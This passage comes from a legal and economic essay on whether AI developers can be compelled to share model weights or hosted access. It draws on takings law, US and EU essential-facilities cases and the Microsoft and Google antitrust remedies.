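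The Court refused to keep the injunction because the Constitution requires compensation for a taking but allows it to be paid afterward. An owner can therefore establish that its trade secrets are property and still be unable to stop their disclosure. Monsanto would have to go through FIFRA's arbitration and could then sue the United States for any shortfall under the Tucker Act, which allows money claims against the federal government. Compensation was measured by the loss in the market value of Monsanto's secret data, so the company would have no claim against the government if the arbitrator awarded that much.

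### Tobacco ingredients and drug prices

In 1996 Massachusetts ordered tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in descending order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies sued before disclosing anything. In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the companies.

Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, thought *Monsanto* was different because it concerned data the company had already submitted. Massachusetts was demanding new disclosures that would destroy secrets the state's own law had long protected. The evidence also suggested that competitors could use the lists to copy valuable brands. Torruella doubted that publication would do enough for public health to justify destroying the secrets. Texas collected similar lists but kept trade secrets confidential,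 and Minnesota reported only the use of particular substances.

Massachusetts replied that the companies could keep their secrets by not selling in the state. Torruella rejected this, saying that permission to sell a lawful product is not a special benefit for which a state can demand trade secrets. Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use in return for its data.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) points out that the three judges in *Reilly* split three ways, and that the companies got an injunction instead of money. The case is therefore weak authority for the idea that courts should normally forbid disclosure. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts have no basis to enjoin a taking if the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation.

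Another appeals court has since taken a much narrower view of the owner's rights. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain certain price increases and allows officials to publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated access to the state's drug market as a benefit comparable to a pesticide registration. The manufacturers challenged the law as a whole before Oregon had published any secrets under it, so they had to show that practically every disclosure would be a taking. The court thought that some disclosures might reveal only part of a secret and leave much of its value intact.

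The manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* (2026), one issue is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any protected expectation of secrecy. The AI developer xAI supports the manufacturers, and its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warns that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would put AI training data and Coca-Cola's formula at risk of forced disclosure. Scherer's *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (2026) reports that the Court asked the federal government for its opinion in June 2026.

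### Three ways to price access

An arbitrator could divide the development cost among the companies that use a trade secret, charge each licensee a royalty on its sales, or charge only the marginal cost of supplying one more licensee. These methods can produce very different payments.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and has to share it with four licensees. Over the model's commercial life, licensee A makes $3 billion in sales from it, B makes $1 billion, C makes $500 million and D makes nothing. Securely supplying the model costs $2 million per licensee. The royalty is 7 percent, the rate Natco paid Bayer. Under the cost-sharing and royalty methods, each licensee also pays its supply cost, which the table leaves out.

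| | Equal share of development cost | 7% royalty | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | $200 million | $210 million | $2 million |
| B pays | $200 million | $70 million | $2 million |
| C pays | $200 million | $35 million | $2 million |
| D pays | $200 million | Nothing | $2 million |
| Total | $800 million | $315 million | $8 million |
| Development cost the owner still bears | $200 million | $685 million | $1 billion |

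Equal cost sharing gives the owner the most here, but it is hard on small companies. C would pay 40 percent of its sales, and D would lose $200 million on a failed product. Companies that expected results like these would not apply, which would defeat the purpose of opening the market. An arbitrator could instead divide the cost in proportion to sales. If the owner had $5.5 billion in sales, A would pay $300 million, B $100 million, C $50 million and D nothing, and the owner would bear $550 million.

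Cost sharing also has to account for the risk of failure. Suppose the developer had only a 50 percent chance of success when it committed the $1 billion. A company that joined at the start would have risked $200 million without knowing whether the model would work. A licensee that waits until the model has succeeded would have to pay $400 million to make the same expected contribution, because half the time there would be no model to license. If the price is only $200 million, companies have good reason to let someone else take the risk. Paying for actual costs can also reward waste, so the arbitrator would need to check the developer's accounts.

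A royalty is easier on a small licensee, which pays only when it sells something. The owner shares the risk that licensees will fail, but earns more if they do well. At 7 percent, licensee sales of $20 billion would bring in $1.4 billion, more than the model cost. But the royalty adds to the cost of each sale, which tends to raise prices. The arbitrator would also have to decide what counts as a sale and, if a company adds the model to an office software package, how much of the subscription price comes from the model.

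Once the model exists, marginal cost pricing is the method that most helps competition. Licensees pay almost nothing, and the payment does not rise with their sales. But the owner must recover its entire original investment from its own customers while competing with four companies that did not have to make that investment. A developer that expected this would be much less willing to spend the next $1 billion. The method makes more sense if the owner has already recovered its costs or is giving up something it gained illegally. The Google search judgment uses it for some of the data Google must share.

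A period of exclusive use can protect incentives under any of these methods. FIFRA's ten years is many times longer than the commercial life of a frontier model, so a comparable period for AI might have to be measured in months.

None of the three methods directly measures the loss in the secret's market value, which is the cost of a taking under *Monsanto*. If sharing reduced that value by $1.5 billion, the developer would be left $700 million short under equal cost sharing and $1.185 billion short under the royalty. Under marginal cost pricing, it would recover none of the loss. If the order was a taking, the government might have to pay the difference.

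### Whether a developer could claim for its weights

A developer that kept its weights secret would have a good argument that they were property. xAI has had more trouble challenging a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but thought xAI's takings claim was unlikely to succeed as pleaded, because xAI had described its secrets too abstractly. xAI has appealed. A developer ordered to hand over its weights could identify the secret much more easily, since the order would name the file.

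The developer could also argue that the order was a direct appropriation, to avoid the *Penn Central* factors. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no successful claim of this kind for a trade secret. One difficulty for xAI is that publication extinguishes a secret without transferring it to anyone. An order to deliver weights to a rival would transfer a working copy, so it would be closer to the order in *Horne*. But the developer would keep its own copy, and the Court in *Monsanto* applied the *Penn Central* factors to forced sharing of secrets. A court would probably do the same here.

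The outcome would then depend heavily on the law in force when the developer trained the model or gave the weights to the government. A developer that trained and sold a model under a statute already requiring it to share the weights would be in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978. Its claim would be stronger if Congress imposed the duty afterwards, and strongest if an agency had obtained the weights for safety testing under a legal promise of confidentiality and later gave them to a competitor.

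Hattingh argues that AI developers could not reasonably assume that a new industry would escape transparency rules, and that laws passed now will shape what they can expect later. This argument is persuasive for summaries of training data, but it is a much bigger step to say that a developer should have expected to give competitors the model itself.

An order to provide hosted access could still lead to a takings claim. FIFRA let rivals benefit from studies they never saw, and the Supreme Court still thought this could be a taking. A developer that already sold hosted access would have a weaker case because the order would only add customers to a service it had chosen to offer, so the dispute would mainly be about the price.

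Even a good takings claim would probably not stop a transfer that Congress had authorised, but the developer could sue afterwards for the lost value. The rule against injunctions in *Monsanto* applies to takings "duly authorized by law", so it would not protect an official acting without legal authority. Compensation would go only to the owner, not to other people harmed by a leaked copy of a dangerous model.

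### When the owner has broken competition law

An antitrust violation would greatly weaken the takings claim. The court would be correcting illegal conduct, and a company cannot reasonably expect to keep advantages it obtained by breaking the law. The developer would have to argue mainly that the order went further than the violation justified.

There were still limits on the price the court could set. In *Hartford-Empire Co. v. United States* (1945), a case about a cartel in glass-making machinery, the Supreme Court allowed compulsory patent licences but refused to make them free. It was reluctant to make even a company that had abused valid patents give them away. TRIPS lets misconduct affect the payment for a patent licence, but its Article 39, which covers trade secrets, has no such rule.

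How far a violation should lower the price depends on how much it helped produce the model. Suppose the developer in the example built its model lawfully and then used exclusive contracts to keep rivals away from customers. Cancelling the contracts would address the violation directly. Making it hand over the weights for $2 million would deprive it of much of the value of an investment the contracts did not produce. A price at marginal cost would be easier to defend if the illegal conduct had brought in the data or money that made the model possible.

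## When competition law makes a firm share what it controls

Competition law usually lets a company choose its customers, and even a monopolist can normally refuse to help a rival. American and European courts have made exceptions, ruling that the refusal was itself illegal when a firm controlled an essential facility, meaning an input that rivals need to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate. Since about 2004 the exceptions have become narrower in the United States and, on the whole, wider in Europe.

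### From the St Louis bridges to the Aspen ski ticket

By the early twentieth century, a group of railway companies controlled the bridges, ferries and terminals at St Louis, where lines from east and west met at the Mississippi. No other railway could practically cross the river there without the group's permission. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court ordered the group to admit, on just and reasonable terms, any railway that wanted to join, or face dissolution. The order was fairly easy to apply, because the owners already shared the crossing and only had to let outsiders in.

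The Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of them decided to run their own local networks, Otter Tail, acting alone, refused to sell them power wholesale or to let them use its transmission lines to bring in power bought elsewhere. It argued that more towns would otherwise leave and its business would decline. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court rejected that argument. Under the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, a company has to keep its customers through better service and lower costs. The Court also noted that no engineering problem had prevented Otter Tail from supplying the towns.

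Lower courts developed a general doctrine from these decisions. MCI wanted to sell long-distance calls but needed AT&T to connect them to its local telephone networks. MCI won a judgment of $1.8 billion, which included the tripling of damages that US antitrust law requires. The Seventh Circuit, in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that AT&T had illegally denied MCI an essential facility. Under its test, a claimant must prove four things:

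- A monopolist controls the essential facility.
- A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
- The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

Penelope Prevolous, quoted in Stanford's *The AT&T Breakup*, reads the last element as also requiring that the firm have no legitimate business reason for refusing. That reading would help an AI developer, which could easily copy a file of weights for a rival but might have a good reason to refuse.

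Two years later, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Aspen Skiing Company without relying on the essential facilities doctrine. The company owned three of the four mountain areas at Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It cancelled the ticket after repeatedly demanding a larger share of the proceeds. The smaller company eventually offered, in effect, to buy Aspen Skiing's tickets at full retail price, and Aspen Skiing still refused. The jury could infer that Aspen Skiing gave up this immediate revenue because it expected to gain later by weakening its rival.

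### *Trinko* and the problem of supervision

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made local telephone companies rent parts of their networks to rivals. In late 1999 several rivals complained that Verizon was leaving their customers' orders unfilled. Verizon settled with the federal regulator by agreeing to pay the US Treasury $3 million, and New York's regulator made it liable for another $10 million to its competitors. The day after the federal settlement, a New York law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T sued Verizon under the Sherman Act.

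In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the US Supreme Court threw out an antitrust claim over Verizon's failure to share its network adequately with rivals. Verizon had never chosen to rent out the parts they wanted, so its reluctance did not suggest that it was sacrificing profits to hurt a rival. Unlike Verizon, the defendants in the earlier Otter Tail and Aspen Skiing cases had refused to sell rivals something they were already selling to others. What Verizon's rivals wanted existed only "deep within the bowels of Verizon", and the company had to build new systems to provide it. The Court neither accepted nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine, but it saw no use for it where a regulator could already order access.

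Justice Scalia's opinion also warned more generally that a company may invest less if it has to share what it builds, and so may a rival that expects to use it. The US Department of Justice made a similar argument in a 2008 report that it withdrew the following year. Scalia added that forcing competitors to negotiate could help them collude. A court that orders sharing also has to set the price, quantity and other terms, which he thought would turn judges into "central planners". Disputes over telephone connections were technical, constantly changing and likely to be extremely numerous. Quoting the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, the Court said that judges should not impose a duty to deal if it requires them to take on "the day-to-day controls characteristic of a regulatory agency".

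This argument is convincing for telephone networks but less so for a simple transfer. A judge can check whether a developer has delivered its weights much more easily than whether it has given a rival equally fast and reliable hosted access for five years. But weights are also much harder to take back than hosted access, so ordering their transfer is more dangerous, even though the owner's compliance is easier to supervise.

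All nine justices agreed that the law firm should lose, but three did not join Scalia's opinion. They would have dismissed the case because Verizon had harmed the firm only indirectly, through AT&T. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the majority for disparaging leveraging, the theory that a company can illegally use power in one market to gain an advantage in another. The Court had endorsed that theory a decade before *Trinko*. Lower courts have nevertheless followed *Trinko* closely. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), Microsoft had offered other software companies access to certain Windows features and then withdrawn it. The Tenth Circuit ruled for Microsoft because Novell had no evidence that Microsoft had given up short-term profits by withdrawing access.

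### Sharing as a remedy for another violation

*Trinko* limits when a refusal to share is illegal. A court has more freedom once it finds that a company broke the law in some other way, because it can then order sharing to restore competition. The US judgments against Microsoft and against Google over its search engine both require sharing, although neither depended on a finding that the company had illegally denied rivals an essential facility.

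A company that wants a developer's weights might therefore do better to prove that the developer used exclusive contracts to keep rivals away from customers. It could then ask for the weights as part of the remedy without meeting the *MCI* test, though it would still need to explain why cancelling the contracts was not enough. The judge would also face the practical problem that worried the Supreme Court, because someone has to supervise the sharing whatever its legal basis.

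### How the European tests developed

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. The European cases on access began with television listings. Broadcasters in Ireland and the UK each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop a publisher, Magill, from selling a combined guide. In 1995 the European Court of Justice upheld an order to license the listings, because viewers wanted a combined guide and Magill could not get the information anywhere else.

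In *Bronner* (1998), the European Court of Justice ruled against Oscar Bronner, the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper, which wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver its paper to subscribers' homes along with Mediaprint's own. The court pointed out that newspapers could also reach readers through shops and the post, even if those methods were less convenient, and that no technical, legal or economic obstacle prevented a competitor from setting up another home-delivery scheme. To show that a second scheme would be uneconomic, Bronner could not rely on its own small circulation and would have had to prove that the scheme would be uneconomic even for a newspaper group of about Mediaprint's size.

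The next major case concerned a copyrighted map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting sales of medicines. Drug companies had become so used to the map that a rival data supplier said it could not sell its reports without using the map. In *IMS Health* (2004), the European Court of Justice confirmed that a company seeking a compulsory licence must intend to offer new products or services for which there is potential demand, not merely duplicate what the owner already sells.

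An EU court loosened the tests in 2007 when it upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally withheld information rivals needed to make their server software work with Windows (Zapata Sevilla, 2024, *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*). In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the company already had a legal duty to open its telephone lines to competitors but offered them unfair terms. The Court of Justice held that the European Commission did not have to prove that access was indispensable. An existing duty to share therefore makes a competition claim easier in Europe, unlike in *Trinko*, where it made the claim harder.

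| Case | What the dominant firm refused | What makes such a refusal an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| *Magill* | A licence for programme listings | It keeps a new product off the market, excludes all competition in a secondary market and has no objective justification |
| *Bronner* | Use of a home-delivery scheme | It is likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant, has no objective justification, and the input has no actual or potential substitute |
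| *IMS Health* | A licence for a copyrighted map | As in *Magill*, where the copyrighted input is indispensable |
| *Microsoft* | Information for connecting software | The input is indispensable, but holding back technical development can replace the new-product condition, and a threat to effective competition is enough |
| *Slovak Telekom* | Fair terms for access the law already required | The terms harm competition, whether or not the input is indispensable |
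| Android Auto | Compatibility with a platform open to outsiders | It can hinder competition and has no objective justification, even if the applicant can survive without access |

### Android Auto and the security defence

Android Auto lets drivers use apps from their phones on a car's built-in screen. In September 2018 the Italian energy company Enel asked Google to make Android Auto work with JuicePass, an app for finding and booking charging stations for electric cars. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it about €102 million in 2021. An Italian court later asked the European Court of Justice how to apply the *Bronner* test.

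The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that Enel did not have to prove Android Auto was indispensable. *Bronner* protects a company's strong interest in keeping what it builds purely for its own business, but Google had built Android Auto partly for outside developers. The full judgment, the European Court of Justice's *Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)* (2025), explains that opening such a platform to one more company does not fundamentally change the business model behind it. It was enough that Android Auto made an app more attractive to consumers and that Google's refusal could hinder competition, even though JuicePass could have stayed in business and grown without it.

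Google connected apps to Android Auto through templates, and it had no template for charging apps. The court accepted that a dominant firm can refuse to make one if connecting the app would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. Otherwise, the firm has to build the template within a reasonable time. It can ask for an appropriate payment that takes into account the applicant's needs, the actual cost of the work and the firm's right to benefit from it.

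Google first told Enel that only media and messaging apps could work with Android Auto. When Enel asked again, Google cited security and the need to allocate its staff and money sensibly. But it had already allowed some outside developers to build custom apps without a template, and in October 2020 it released a trial template for charging apps. Google could evidently deal with any security problem. In October 2025 Italy's highest administrative court found no real objective justification for Google's refusal, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision*. The court upheld the finding of abuse but told the competition authority to recalculate the fine.

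### Applying the tests to a frontier model

A company seeking access to a frontier model would first have to prove that its developer had monopoly power or, in Europe, a dominant position. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier. With that many competitors, none is obviously dominant in AI models as a whole. A developer could be dominant in a narrower market, such as models that find flaws in software, if it were far ahead and customers could not switch.

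The company would then have to show that it could not manage without the model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with downloadable weights, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by the research group Epoch AI (October 2026).

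On these figures, a claim under *Bronner* would fail for most businesses. A company building a customer service system or a legal research tool can download Kimi, adapt it and run it on rented computers. It can also buy hosted access from several closed developers. Performance that is three months behind may be less attractive, but in *Bronner* sending newspapers by post counted as an alternative even though it was less attractive than home delivery. The claim would probably fail under *MCI* too, since a competitor that already has a reasonable alternative does not need to duplicate the developer's model.

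Litigation is also much slower than AI development. Seven years passed between Enel's first request and the final Italian ruling, about 28 times Kimi's lag. The competition authority alone took more than two years to decide Enel's complaint. Unless a court granted access while the case was pending, free models would probably overtake the disputed one long before its developer had to hand it over. A useful order would also have to cover future models, and somebody would have to supervise it for years.

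Cybersecurity is a harder case because a model that is unusually good at finding flaws is also unusually useful to an attacker. A security company with a model six months behind might miss flaws that a competitor's software finds, and its customers could suffer serious attacks in the meantime. But a stronger argument that the company needs the weights may also give the developer a stronger reason to refuse. Raschka and Epoch AI made their lag estimates separately and used different measures, so the difference between the estimates does not prove that open models are especially weak in cybersecurity.

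Access could become indispensable if the gap widened and stayed wide. The companies that publish weights are free to stop. Open models trained partly on the outputs of closed models could fall behind if the leading companies restricted hosted access. A business that cannot use Chinese models for legal or security reasons already has to start from Ergo. Raschka's comparison also excludes any stronger models that developers keep for internal use. If one developer stayed two years ahead of every competitor, open or closed, a court could reasonably conclude that there was no substitute.

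Even then, a rival laboratory could have trouble meeting the new-product condition. If it only wanted to sell the same model under another name, *IMS Health* would count against it. A company that wanted to use the model to create a new kind of medical software would have a better argument, but it would also need to show that the refusal threatened competition in the market for that software. That is difficult when other companies are successfully selling similar products built on other models.

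The result could depend on whether the company asked for hosted access or weights. In the United States, a developer that sold hosted access to everyone except one competitor would be rather like Otter Tail. If it had never supplied its weights to anyone, they would be more like the inner parts of Verizon's network. If the competitor could already buy hosted access, the developer could cite the Supreme Court's view in *Trinko* that the essential facilities doctrine serves no purpose where access exists.

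European law could lead to a similar distinction. A programming interface that a developer has opened to outside businesses looks a lot like Android Auto, so a competitor denied access might not have to prove that the interface was indispensable. A competitor seeking the weights could argue that the model itself is the platform and that the developer trained it for outsiders to use. The developer would have a good argument that adding another customer to its hosted service leaves its business model intact, while giving a competitor the weights would let that competitor sell the same service. That argument would be weaker if the developer had already licensed its weights to a cloud computing company.

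### Whether AI models tend towards monopoly

How often these claims might succeed depends on how the market develops. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most advanced models is a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several. Their reasons, as Zapata Sevilla summarises them, include economies of scale, first-mover advantages and privileged access to data, computing power and skilled staff. Vipra and Korinek expect more competition among less advanced models.

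Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply it at a lower cost than two could. This means C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity, Q is the total that customers want, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts the two companies would each produce to meet it. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering everyone's queries costs another $1 billion, however many companies share the work. One company would spend $2 billion, while two companies that each trained a model would spend $3 billion between them.

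Goldstein and Salib reply that the second company does not have to spend another $1 billion. Each further improvement in a model takes a disproportionate increase in computing power, while better algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance. A follower can therefore produce a comparable model about six months later for a fraction of the price. If that took $50 million in the example, the two companies would together spend $2.05 billion. That is still more than one company would spend alone, so the market could meet the strict definition of a natural monopoly. But $50 million is a much lower barrier to entry than $1 billion, and a rival that can afford it does not need a court to order the leader to share its weights.

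They also doubt that having many users will protect the leaders. Developers used to improve their models mainly by training them on more human-produced data, which could favour whoever had the most users. Much progress now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to correct answers. A new company can build such environments without millions of customers, though it still needs good engineers and a lot of computing power.

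Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, is sceptical of intervention for a different reason. Technology companies that seemed unbeatable have often lost their position quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone and Android appeared. Barnett also finds that AI developers usually work with several large technology companies without giving any of them exclusive rights. This is useful evidence about partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, but it does not settle what should happen when a developer refuses access. A dominant company's eventual decline also does not help companies that went out of business before it.

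In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman favour making rules in advance over waiting for lawsuits. Antitrust cases can take years and deal with one company's behaviour at a time, and US courts have narrowed many of the relevant doctrines. Narechania and Sitaraman propose adapting the law of railways, electricity and other utilities, which can require a company to serve customers without discrimination, connect its systems with others, charge regulated prices or stay out of businesses that depend on its own network. *Trinko* gives the proposal some support, because the Supreme Court thought regulators were better equipped than judges to oversee sharing.

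Narechania and Sitaraman do not think open models solve the problem. Developers vary widely in how open they make their models, and anyone who downloads one still needs chips and data centres. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, Nvidia had an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI graphics processors, and three companies dominated cloud computing. Goldstein and Salib deliberately exclude those markets from their analysis, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The current gap between open and closed models supports Goldstein and Salib's position on the models themselves. But a company that cannot get enough computing power would gain little from a copy of someone else's weights, and rules for chips or cloud services would help it more.

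Goldstein and Salib also oppose utility-style regulation of prices and quality, because the prospect of temporary market power encourages developers to pay for the next model. Zapata Sevilla shares the concern about investment and notes that telecommunications regulation was supposed to open markets but is still expanding after more than twenty years. Zapata Sevilla proposes a strict standard under which refusing access to an AI model would be illegal only if excluding competition was the sole explanation. A court would look for objective evidence, such as a developer giving up short-term profits to harm competitors, as Aspen Skiing did.

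The Android Auto judgment came six months after Zapata Sevilla's article and took a different approach. A dominant company that has opened its platform to outsiders now needs a recognised justification for keeping a competitor out. Under Zapata Sevilla's standard, almost any credible safety concern would defeat a claim for access, even if the developer could easily have addressed that concern. That standard would protect investment, but it would also give developers a reason to describe every commercial refusal as a safety decision.

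### Telling a safety reason from a pretext

A developer might refuse to share its model weights with a competitor both because it sincerely fears that the competitor would let criminals steal them and because it wants less competition. A court therefore has to consider whether the danger is real and whether refusing access is a reasonable response to it.

In Europe, it is uncertain which dangers justify refusing access. The Android Auto judgment concerned threats to the security or integrity of the platform. Someone with a copy of a model's weights could study them to find ways around the safeguards on the hosted version, which seems close to that kind of threat. If the model helped a stranger make a weapon, that would endanger the public but might not harm the platform. A court would probably be reluctant to ignore such a serious risk, but the developer would be asking it to extend the defence.

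The EU has been wary of companies that take it upon themselves to protect public safety. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails and claimed that the nails were dangerous. In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), an EU court said that public authorities and safety laws existed to deal with dangerous products, and that a dominant firm should not try to eliminate them on its own initiative. Hilti had not complained to the British authorities about the nails. An AI developer could answer that it was limiting the spread of its own product, which is easier to defend than suppressing someone else's. It would still be more believable if it had warned regulators about the danger it cites before a competitor asked for access.

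American courts are especially suspicious when competitors make such decisions together. A professional society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) because it amounted to saying that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement among the leading AI developers to withhold their weights could therefore be legally riskier than each developer deciding separately to withhold them. The developers would have a better defence than the engineers if they could point to a specific security risk and continued to compete on price and performance.

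The developer's treatment of other customers would be important evidence. If it refused to give a competitor its weights because the competitor's data centre was insecure, but had already supplied them to a business partner with weaker protection, the safety explanation would be hard to believe. The explanation would be equally doubtful if the developer dropped its objections once the competitor offered more money, unless the money paid for better security. A written risk assessment from before the request would help the developer, particularly if the developer had followed it when that meant losing a profitable sale.

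A court could also look at what the developer offered instead. If the weights were too dangerous to release, the developer might still be able to provide hosted access, with the same safeguards and monitoring it used for other customers. That would not satisfy a competitor that wanted to modify the model freely, but it would be a serious response to the risk. A developer that also refused the competitor hosted access, but sold it to similar companies, would need a separate explanation.

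## How courts have run orders to share technology with rivals

When a court orders a company to share its technology, someone has to work out what the company must deliver, who can have it, and whether it arrives in a usable form. American judges have handled these questions on a large scale for Microsoft's Windows and Google's search engine. Both orders relied on a technical committee of outside experts, and both dealt with valuable secrets that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, though neither covered model weights.

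### The Microsoft judgment of 2002

In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers, partly by obstructing Netscape's web browser. The court also threw out a lower court's order to split the company in two. Microsoft then settled with the Justice Department and some of the states that had sued. In November 2002 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered a consent decree based on the settlement, and she entered a similar judgment for the states that had refused to settle.

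Microsoft had to publish the interfaces that its own browser, media player and similar programs used to work with Windows. It also had to license its communications protocols, the rules that Windows computers followed when exchanging messages with Microsoft's servers. A rival that knew these rules could build a server that worked with Windows computers as smoothly as Microsoft's did. The price and other terms had to be reasonable and non-discriminatory, and licensees could use the protocols only to communicate with Windows. Microsoft did not have to hand over the Windows source code.

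The judgment's security exception let Microsoft withhold parts of an interface or protocol, including encryption keys, if disclosing them would compromise the security of particular systems used for purposes such as encryption, authentication, virus protection or preventing piracy. Microsoft could also refuse to disclose something if a government agency lawfully ordered it not to.

For security-related technology that it did have to license, Microsoft could require a licensee to:

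- have no history of software piracy or deliberate infringement of intellectual property
- have a reasonable business need for the technology, for a product it was planning or already selling
- meet reasonable, objective standards showing that its business was genuine and viable
- pay for an outside tester, approved by Microsoft, to check that its program used the technology properly

These conditions are an early version of the screening in the Google judgment, except that Microsoft applied them itself. It decided whether rivals' businesses were viable, even though it had a commercial reason to keep them out. It had to use objective standards, which limited its discretion, and a rejected applicant could complain to the government.

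The security exception was controversial before the judgment took effect. Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, testified in May 2002 that Microsoft expected to withhold a protocol because it contained a programming mistake that attackers could exploit. The danger was real, but fixing the mistake would have removed it. A permanent exemption for flawed software would let a company keep its technology secret by leaving the flaws in place.

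The technical committee had three members, all software experts. The government plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, whose members could interview Microsoft's staff and examine its source code but had to keep what they learned confidential. The committee investigated complaints and tried to resolve them, but only the plaintiffs could ask the judge to enforce the judgment. The plaintiffs could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court, which probably made it easier for Microsoft's engineers to speak openly.

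### Years of unusable documentation

Microsoft began offering protocol licences in August 2002, and the judgment was due to expire in November 2007. Most of that time went into writing down how the protocols worked.

Microsoft had never needed a complete description of its protocols for outsiders. Its own engineers could read the source code or ask a colleague, and over the years they had added features without recording every detail. The first documents it gave licensees were incomplete and hard to use. The technical committee had engineers try to build working software from them, which exposed gaps that a reader might have missed. By 2006 the documents had so many problems that Microsoft restarted much of the work, and it agreed to a two-year extension of its duty to license the protocols.

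In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the rest of the judgment to November 2009 as well. She blamed the long delay in producing complete and usable documentation but stressed that the extension was not a punishment. Microsoft agreed to a further extension that kept the judgment in force until May 2011, so the five-year order lasted eight and a half years.

Microsoft's experience in Europe suggests that some of the delay can be explained without bad faith, but that penalties can affect compliance. The European Commission ordered it in 2004 to disclose similar information and fined it €280.5 million in 2006 because the documentation was still inadequate. In February 2008, five months after losing its appeal in Europe, Microsoft put more than 30,000 pages of protocol documentation online for anyone to read.

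A company that received a trained AI model would need to know which software and settings the developer uses to run it, and these may be just as poorly documented. A judge who checked only that the model file had arrived could miss gaps in the documentation.

### What Google has to share

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. Google had paid companies such as Apple and Samsung to make it the exclusive default search engine. It received far more queries than its rivals and used the data to improve its results and attract still more users.

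Judge Mehta limited default agreements to one year and ordered Google to share some of what it had gained through its exclusive contracts. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban all payments for default placement. The final judgment of December 5, 2025 lasts six years, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's accompanying *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives the reasons for its detailed terms.

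| What Google shares | What the rival receives | Price | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index data | A list of the web pages Google has indexed, with their addresses, duplicates, spam scores and the dates Google first and last visited them | Marginal cost | The rival cannot sell or pass on the data without permission |
| User data | Data from US users that Google used to build two of its systems, called GLUE and RankEmbed | Marginal cost | As for index data, and Google must first apply privacy safeguards |
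| Search results | Google's answers to queries from the rival's users, delivered through an API | No worse than any other customer's | A falling cap on the share of queries |
| Text advertisements | Google's advertisements, to show beside the rival's results | No worse than any other customer's | Google can apply ordinary restrictions on display |

A rival can use the index data to see which pages exist and which are probably spam, saving it a lot of work exploring the web. The user data helps it learn which results people find useful. Neither gives it Google's method of ranking pages. The judgment expressly excludes intellectual property and trade secrets "such as algorithms, ranking signals, or post-trained LLMs". LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants.

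The plaintiffs had included this exclusion in their own proposed judgment, so Mehta did not have to decide whether Google should hand over a finished model. A rival would probably struggle to argue that the words "post-trained" leave open a claim to an earlier version, because the exclusion covers trade secrets generally and Google keeps those weights secret too. The order gives rivals material to build better products but does not require Google to hand over its own.

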